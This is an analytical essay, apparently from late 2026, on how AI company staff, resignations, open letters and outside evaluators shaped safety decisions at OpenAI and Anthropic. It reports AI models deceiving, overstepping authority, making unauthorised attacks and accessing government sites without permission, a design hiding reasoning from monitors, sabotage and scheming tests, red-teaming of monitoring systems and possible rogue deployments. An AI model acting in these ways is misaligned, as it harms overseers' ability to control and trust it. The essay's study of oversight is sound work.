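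After the alarm, OpenAI could have corrected the mistake and carried on training, but somebody decided that this wasn't enough. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes the company's promise to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, since its agents had accessed US government websites without authorisation and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Safety staff may have argued for the pause, or executives may have been frightened enough to pause without them, but this evidence doesn't show who argued for what.

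### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of inside influence. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and the model wasn't among those whose training OpenAI had paused. Its faults were deception and overstepping its authority, but the 2025 framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. No rule in that framework obviously required OpenAI to hold the model back, so the decision seems to have been a judgment somebody made.

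Shelving the model also hurt OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the announcement came a day before the company's developer conference and that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But the harm was limited, because OpenAI still had a recent model to sell and planned to train later models from the same base as the one it shelved. NPR described the decision as a delay.

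On the day of the announcement, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Staff letters and public warnings, such as one from the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, had added to the pressure. Jackson sees signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to look careful. He also expects some people to dismiss the announcement as an attempt to make the model sound impressive, but he thinks many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers.

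The strongest outside reason may have been a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published the same day. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI would have found it hard to defend a successor that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on its own alignment tests.

If Altman meant it when he called the decision normal business, nobody at the top needed persuading, and the researchers contributed by finding the problem. A decision that executives first opposed and then accepted would be clearer evidence of persuasion, but companies seldom publish their internal disagreements.

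### Pay, selection and changing views

Insiders can stop wanting to object, partly because they own shares in the company. An employee who owns 0.001% of a $2 trillion company has $20 million in shares, and loses $1 million if delaying a model lowers the share price by 5%. A Brookings article argues that staff have less incentive than leaders to maximise the share price at all costs, and a founder has far more dollars at stake. But $1 million may matter more to an engineer with a mortgage than a much larger sum does to a billionaire.

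Companies often arrange pay to reward people for staying, at least for the first few years. 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should, an effect known as "golden handcuffs". Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in an AI company.

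These ties extend to people who give career advice. 80,000 Hours recommends an article by Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk, and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he co-founded the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

Recruitment can favour optimists. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. A Brookings piece describes an urge at some AI companies to hire only "true believers", and expresses hope that employees who help choose their colleagues will resist it.

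Departures can have the same effect as biased hiring. Suppose 30 of 100 employees worry about catastrophic risk, and each year 20% of them leave, compared with 10% of the others. After four years, about 12 of the worried and 46 of the others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 30% to 21% although nobody has changed their mind. New recruits could make up the difference. The Brookings commentary predicts that the replacements for people who resign in frustration will often share their ideas, but that seems optimistic if the company prefers believers.

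Other employees do change their minds, some because they have learned something. A person who sees a company's safety work up close may find it better than expected. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because people at the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. Social pressure is more likely to cause smaller shifts, which the employee will find hard to tell from a justified change of opinion because both feel like being convinced.

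Drift can even make an insider more persuasive. Suppose the enthusiast in the earlier example comes to object to only 20% of dangerous releases and 1% of safe ones. Each objection now multiplies the odds of danger by 20, raising the probability from 10% to 69%. Managers would take these rare objections very seriously, but they would hear none about eight in ten dangerous releases. To reduce the risk of drift, 80,000 Hours advises people to keep friends outside the company, spend time with others who share their concern, and stay financially and psychologically ready to quit.

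### Dependence on goodwill

Persuasion also fails when managers stop listening or reassign the people they used to listen to. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to research on AI reasoning. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also given up the post. Candela had become an intern on a healthcare team and said he wanted to get back to building things. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in the summer of 2026, less than a year after she joined. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* warns against assuming that such departures share a motive. Whatever the reason a manager leaves, an employee who has spent a year earning that manager's trust has to start again with the next one.

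Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The researchers denied any misconduct. Wang said OpenAI had told her the reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. The three wrote that OpenAI was still making up its procedures when Korbak spoke to outside evaluators during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

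Balesni's case bears most directly on persuasion, because he had been working inside the company to keep advanced models open to monitoring. The researchers wrote that board members and executives had supported him, that he had kept his managers informed, and that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. If their account is right, support from some leaders doesn't protect an employee from others, whereas OpenAI's account implies that insiders can lose their jobs by mishandling the confidential information that makes them useful. The researchers also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI agreed with them that the industry should keep its models open to monitoring and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, so the company may do part of what they wanted without them.

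Safety staff in some other industries can rely on regulators as well as their employer's goodwill. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports the views of David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches before he resigned. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. Regulators in those industries can shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft, so they can still prevent an accident if a safety manager fails to persuade the company. Jackson argues for similar government powers over AI releases. He thinks OpenAI was probably right about GPT-6.1 Astra, but that no private company should make such decisions alone.

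80,000 Hours advises people not to make influence over a company's culture or decisions a big reason for taking a job there, but to treat it as a bonus if they expect to do good in other ways. It says that internal complaints and resignations probably make no difference in many cases and can backfire, and that a badly argued warning may leave colleagues thinking the case for caution is weak. It therefore suggests that employees spend almost all their time doing their jobs well and be selective about which issues they contest. That advice dates from August 2024, but it fits what happened at OpenAI two years later. The people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra and built the monitoring system were doing their ordinary work, and managers could use their results when they had reason to.

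## Letters, resignations and public warnings by staff

When staff can't persuade their managers, some take the argument outside the company by signing joint letters, resigning and explaining why, or disclosing information that the company wants to keep private. Signing a letter takes a minute and seldom leads to dismissal, so a letter can show how many people hold a view but not how strongly they hold it. Resigning means giving up a salary and often shares, so it is good evidence of one person's sincerity but poor evidence of what colleagues think. Disclosure carries the highest risk of dismissal or a lawsuit, but it can give the public facts, whereas letters and resignations mostly give opinions.

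### The letters of 2023 and 2024

The staff letter with the clearest effect so far sought Altman's return to OpenAI, not greater caution. After the board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many also stood to lose money, since the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within a week. Staff can evidently overrule a board when nearly all of them agree, but here they overruled the people whose job was to restrain the company. A letter demanding slower development would need support from much the same group.

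Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Some criticised the company as they left, while others kept quiet. OpenAI had tied its non-disparagement agreements to departing employees' shares, so people who criticised the company could miss lucrative deals, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees who said nothing had no complaint or had signed an agreement. After journalists exposed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI released most former staff from them.

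In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks from AI break no law. They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

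California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk (roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage). The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists but does not have to prove that the company broke a law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

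But the act covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out most capabilities researchers. It protects what these staff tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act, but not social media posts or conversations with outside researchers. The right the 13 asked for, to warn the public, therefore still depends mostly on the employer.

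### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reports that he meant a series of connected crises, not just AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. Without one, readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had done anything wrong, and the company had no specific accusation to answer.

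Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in a New York Times essay about advertising in ChatGPT. People had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and careers. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports her argument that an advertising business built on those conversations could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She thought OpenAI might already be weakening its principles to keep people using the product. Her claim was narrower than Sharma's but more useful to journalists and regulators, who could ask OpenAI what data it used to choose ads.

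Other staff also acted together that spring, mostly over different issues. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that Google DeepMind workers in Britain voted in May to unionise so they could oppose military uses of the company's AI. More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that recorded how they used their computers and trained AI on the data.

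### "Pacing the Frontier"

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly, according to nine people quoted in a New York Times article reprinted by The Irish Times.

On 28 July, about a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement said that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Society might need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134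 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the executives who signed included Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google.

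*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a count that compares the signatures with the number of people listing each company as their employer on LinkedIn. By that measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The organisers seem to have focused on senior technical staff, so the share of researchers who signed was probably much higher. Even so, the letter fell far short of the near-unanimous support that brought Altman back.

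Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within a day, which made it safer to sign but also weak evidence of pressure from staff. An employee who signs the same statement as the chief executive isn't putting much pressure on him, and a request to the government requires nothing of a company until the government acts. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said when he signed that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which would have been a harder request for them to grant.

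The letter's wording was mild enough to attract signers who disagreed about slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who didn't sign, objected that the letter played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it. Nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring, he added. In reply, thezvi said that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

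The letter showed worried employees how many colleagues agreed with them. One reason Schulman gave for signing was that it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An employee who thinks they are alone may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric, but they have less to fear once more than a thousand people have signed, including their own chief scientist. That may help explain why so many staff spoke under their own names six weeks later.

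### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on vast amounts of data, and had moved that year from OpenAI to Anthropic, which he considered more careful. He said he was leaving because both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). His comments drew more than 150 million views within days.

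*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. Coxon didn't believe private companies should make such decisions alone.

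He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His warning was therefore a prediction by someone who knew the work well, and it disclosed no misconduct that a regulator could investigate.

Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He could therefore say that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, in answer to people who often dismiss AI companies' warnings as advertising for how powerful their products are. He still owned shares in OpenAI. In November he called them "blood money" at a Stanford University event but said he liked money, which drew ridicule. A few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's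 *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

Within hours of the resignation, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

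Hubinger's statement about Anthropic's lack of a plan is better evidence than the 10% figure, which attracted more attention but is a personal estimate that nobody can check. He was in a position to know, and the statement reflected badly on his employer and, to some extent, on his own work. Joe Benton, whom he had managed on Anthropic's safety team, vouched for his sincerity. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) pointed out that Hubinger had been working on these problems for almost a decade, since before language models were lucrative.

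The story lost details as it spread. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* gave Hubinger's estimate as Coxon's reason for leaving. Its readers would have missed the more surprising fact that someone still working at Anthropic had published the estimate.

### How staff organised afterwards

One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we’ve all been saying". Employees at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to the Irish Times reprint, which draws on interviews with a dozen employees. Six of them said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would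 kill everyone.

Benton had left Anthropic in late August and was about to join METR. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it straight away. He thought that merely holding AI progress at its present pace could be a success, and that engineers could build the technical means. But he doubted that the political will would appear while nobody outside the companies could see what they were doing. He therefore wanted companies to report near-misses as well as accidents, disclose how fast their models were improving and let independent assessors check their safety frameworks.

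Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She addressed people who were wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage.

Staff can act as a union. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* explains that US labour law protects "concerted activity", which can be as little as two employees acting together over their working conditions. A company may not dismiss them for belonging to such a group or for planning demands. Many safety issues are also workplace issues, including the size of the safety team and whether AI will take over researchers' jobs. Workers who strike over a purely public danger lose their protection from dismissal, but the article argues that companies would hesitate to fire dozens of researchers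 they can barely replace. The law doesn't protect supervisors, who often have the most influence.

The article's most ambitious idea is a deal between staff at rival companies. Suppose OpenAI wants to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and Altman says that Anthropic will do so if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's organisers could ask Anthropic's whether they would strike against such a model too. If they would, neither company needs to fear that the other will get ahead. Unions face less antitrust scrutiny than companies that make agreements with each other, though according to the article this particular deal may be on the edge of legality. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could also still build the model.

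### Amodei's essay and what followed by December

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He used "pace" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not stopping training. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes him as warning that AI might be able to lead a swarm that takes over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

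He proposed three steps, which Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) sets out:

1. Frontier companies give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, including desks, badges and laptops. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. The US government allows companies to agree on safety standards together, if necessary by waiving antitrust law.
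3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that companies in China and elsewhere don't speed up while American companies hold back.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also backed the essay.

The first step produced results fairly quickly. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had the promised access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. OpenAI can remove confidential information from what they publish and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements make it harder for either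 company to hide a serious problem, but don't oblige anyone to slow down.

Evidence of slower development is harder to find. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models in November. Anthropic sold shares to the public that month at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so investors either expected it to keep moving fast or thought caution would be profitable. Coxon joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the first day of trading. He said that only political action would slow the companies down, and that Anthropic should refuse to build AI that improves itself.

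Around the start of December, Amodei announced that Anthropic would take several measures to slow the development of its next model for safety reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese news report. Of the public calls, this comes closest to a commitment by Anthropic to delay its own work. Its significance will depend on how long the delay lasts and whether Anthropic keeps to it when a competitor releases a better model.

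A second essay by Amodei also set out a framework for regulation, so he was evidently not satisfied with what governments had done by then. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) reports that the essay ran to 4,033 words and gave one sentence to a measure of AI capability that OpenAI had published. Shaya Zarkesh, an engineer who had left Anthropic in late summer, took that as a sign that the companies were still talking past each other.

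Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes the problem in more detail than Coxon did. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built internal research tools. He still believes its founders were sincere, but argues that staff who think their company is likelier than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. By his account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see advancing it as desirable. He worries that this reasoning also gives staff a motive to believe the worst of OpenAI, which makes it harder to agree on a joint slowdown.

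### What disclosure costs

Most public statements in 2026 revealed little new about what companies were doing. The main facts about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI and METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate. Someone may have disclosed more in September, when a news article reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a design that improved its performance but hid more of its reasoning from people.

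OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, its security team asked Wang, Korbak and Balesni to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on the encrypted messaging service Signal. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt at Redwood Research and dismissed them on 1 October. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, and that OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that talking to METR was his job.

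Astral Codex Ten says the accusations of leaking are probably false, while OpenAI stands by its decision and says it found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the evidence. Either way, other employees have learned that the company may ask to inspect their private messages, and that helping an outside investigation doesn't protect them from suspicion.

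Leopold Aschenbrenner had a similar dispute with OpenAI in 2024. He had told some board members in a memo that the company's protection against theft by foreign governments was "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI later fired him for leaking, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had checked for sensitive information before showing it to outside researchers. OpenAI disputed many of his claims about its work.

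Astral Codex Ten describes how companies catch people who disclose information. They can count how often each employee opened a leaked document, since someone agonising over whether to leak it tends to reread it. They also check who had already complained internally about the same subject. The 2024 "right to warn" letter proposed that staff go public only after internal channels had failed, so an employee who follows that advice becomes an obvious suspect. The article recommends first getting legal advice from Psst, a nonprofit that helps tech workers who are thinking of disclosing something or resigning.

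### What the order of events can prove

The Hugging Face attack came before the staff letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay in the summer of 2026. It could have caused each of them separately, so their order doesn't show that one led to the next. Employees met because of the attack. Coxon said that incidents like it had increased his fears until something "kind of snapped". Amodei named it as one of two warning signs behind his essay, along with early evidence that AI was helping to improve itself.

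The executives also held similar views already. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* notes that Anthropic had raised the idea of slowing or suspending development in early June, before the attack became public. Altman said in late July that companies might have to slow down voluntarily, and after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. OpenAI's two-week training pause, the most disruptive measure of the summer, came in August, before Coxon resigned.

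Staff probably affected when Amodei published and the words he used. He could have published in October or waited until after Anthropic's share sale, but he published four days after a resignation that had made the company look reckless. The title of his piece also echoes the staff letter, which had made "pacing" a term people could endorse without calling for a halt. He would have had good reason not to credit a departing employee with changing his mind, so his account doesn't rule out a larger effect.

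Altman told a company meeting that week that OpenAI could slow its development, perhaps together with other companies, but that some might refuse, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). His remarks committed OpenAI to less than they seemed to, because if every company makes its slowdown conditional on the others, they can all promise to slow down without any of them having to start. Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators was a stronger commitment because it had no such condition. Admitting evaluators wasn't entirely new, since METR and Redwood researchers had already spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

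### Whether Coxon should have stayed

Coxon gave up very little influence by leaving. He had worked on capabilities at Anthropic for four months, so he had no authority over safety and had had little time to build a reputation. Anything he said in a meeting probably would not have reached members of Congress, several of whom called for investigations or new regulation the week he resigned. His resignation also took a skilled pretraining researcher out of the AI race, though Anthropic could presumably hire another.

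People who favour staying can point to Hubinger. Without his reply, Anthropic's defenders might have dismissed Coxon as a young man who had barely arrived. Hubinger could confirm the central claim with more authority because he still worked there and had spent years on the problem. But he was replying to Coxon, and without the resignation Benton might have waited months to write. Coxon's resignation got people to listen, and those who had stayed or knew the safety team gave them reasons to believe him. If everyone who agreed with Coxon had left with him, nobody inside could have confirmed what he said or pressed the executives afterwards.

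Coxon's success is a poor guide to what the next person to resign can expect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning had spread when so many earlier ones hadn't. Sharma, Hitzig, Coxon, Benton, Zarkesh and OpenAI's David Robinson all publicly explained their resignations in 2026. If one in six such resignations has an effect like Coxon's, someone deciding whether to quit should expect about a sixth of that effect on average, or less if the public gets used to such warnings. A senior safety researcher would also give up far more influence by resigning than Coxon did.

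Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. An employee who expects this would lose few years of inside influence by resigning, but threatening to resign also gives the employee more leverage now than it will later. The article suggests that employees first threaten to resign unless they get something specific. Coxon made no such demand, so it is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have conceded anything to keep him. After four months there, he could not have asked for much alone, but a group of his colleagues might have.

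## What insiders and outsiders each do better

A researcher who leaves an AI company is free to criticise it but can no longer change its systems. A 2026 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers publish, guesses that the top 500 outsiders now do more to make AI go well than any single frontier company or government. It also guesses that they do about twice as much good as the leading company today, but will do about half as much as that company in the critical last months before AI systems take over the work.

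The author expects the decline because many outsiders will take jobs at the companies and insiders will have more money, more computing power and better models. The most important work of the final months, such as installing safety measures and assigning tasks to AI systems, will also suit insiders. These figures are guesses, and the author admits that most of the essay's numbers come from intuition. Comparing outsiders with one company at a time also makes outsiders look stronger, because several companies employ safety staff.

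### Changing systems and studying new models

The author guesses that insiders at a careful company are 3 to 100 times more productive than outsiders at reducing the risk from that company's AI. Insiders know which safety techniques the company already uses and have unpublished data on how well they work. They also have permission to change its systems and more computing power. On this estimate, 500 outsiders could accomplish as much as 167 insiders at this task or only as much as five. It is hard to dispute that insiders have an advantage, since outsiders can't install a monitor in a system they aren't allowed to change.

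Outsiders can still find faults in what insiders have built. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that an Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise. In the autumn, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. The outsiders brought a fresh perspective, but they needed insiders to give them access and to fix the problems they found.

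Insiders usually have better access to unreleased models, though some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Outsiders who get access must accept considerable secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes. A researcher who notices something odd can't freely show it to a colleague on another project.

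The LessWrong essay suggests that some sensitive research may be safer outside AI companies, because companies leak information through spies, hackers and Bay Area parties. But outside organizations can be attacked too. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Outsiders could also help a careful company by working on questions of strategy that AI can't yet automate, or by writing training data. They could repeat the company's research independently to check that neither a scheming AI nor a disloyal employee had sabotaged it, though the author considers this last idea rather far-fetched.

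### Research that several companies can use

An outsider can offer the same technique to every company, whereas research done inside one company mostly stays there. Companies worry about helping competitors and may be reluctant to adopt a rival's ideas. The essay's guess is that inside research loses about 20% of its value for this reason.

Even if that guess is right, it is a weak reason to stay outside. An insider who is 25% more productive than an outsider makes up for the 20% loss, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. An insider who is three times as productive would contribute 2.4 times as much as an outsider. The loss matters only for research that outsiders can do almost as well, such as experiments on openly available models.

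Companies do share some of their safety work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and OpenAI published its findings that August. A month later, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presented tests for hidden misalignment, developed with Apollo Research, and an early method for reducing it. The work that companies keep private is probably the least flattering. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. The loss may therefore be well above 20% for embarrassing results and close to zero for results that make a company look responsible.

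Outside groups can also examine competing companies' models and decline to endorse one. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of two models dated 5 February 2026. Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An employee whose manager was waiting to launch the model would probably find it harder to refuse.

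### How the advice depends on the company

The essay advises outsiders who want to reduce the risk from a careful company's AI to work there. Its advice differs for a careless company where 10 to 30 worried employees control about 3% of the computing power, much like the ten in Shlegeris's scenario. Those employees would be too busy installing safety measures to invent any, so the essay, like Shlegeris, recommends that outsiders develop techniques for them.

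Insiders would also explain the risks to the company's leaders, while outsiders would explain them to officials and the public. A company has power over its own staff through their jobs, shares and confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can be more hostile. They could look for flaws in the company's safety case or test its models for dangerous abilities. If insiders ran these tests, people might suspect them of hiding abilities to avoid regulation or exaggerating them for publicity.

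Outsiders can also influence companies by embarrassing them. The author thinks companies may have made jailbreaks a priority because outsiders kept demonstrating them. If so, someone who wanted models to resist jailbreaks might have done as much good by breaking them from outside as by strengthening them from inside.

The essay is pessimistic about a company with no staff worried about AI safety, because nobody there would adopt a technique that outsiders had developed. Outsiders could speak to its leaders directly, or look for safety measures that also improve the product, but the company probably knows more than they do about improving its models. They could also strengthen the world's defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, though these might not hold against a superintelligence. The essay even raises the option of helping a more careful rival go faster if the company is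 bad enough. This is risky because outsiders might misjudge which company is more careful.

Outsiders could also try to slow down either kind of careless company. They could hold it to its promises to investors or governments, or press a government to withdraw a model or shut the company down. According to the essay, the better obstacles are those that a company can overcome only by behaving responsibly, since these slow careless companies and give them a reason to improve.

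The author divides the case for outsiders into percentages. Careless companies with a few worried staff account for the largest share, 33%, while careless companies with none account for 11% and careful companies for 4%. Most of the rest comes from work such as neutral auditing and longer-term planning. But 15 of the 33 points come from directly reducing the risks at companies with a few worried staff, and for that work the author thinks outsiders should probably try to join those staff or move to a careful company.

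### Checking what companies claim

Insiders have more evidence about their company's safety, but also more reasons to interpret it generously. According to the essay, if a company builds an AI that takes over, many of its staff may have sincerely believed, on flimsy evidence, that it was safe. Leaders may also have kept bad news from the staff to prevent a revolt. People may take more care to make defensible claims if they expect outsiders to examine them.

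METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what an outsider can add. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Colleagues who already accept a conclusion have less reason to check the argument for it.

Outside evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, including the models' unedited reasoning. It concluded that AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but all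 could remove their confidential information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

METR acknowledged that wanting to keep good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for being candid about these compromises. Still, readers could not learn which of the four companies was the most careless.

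### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

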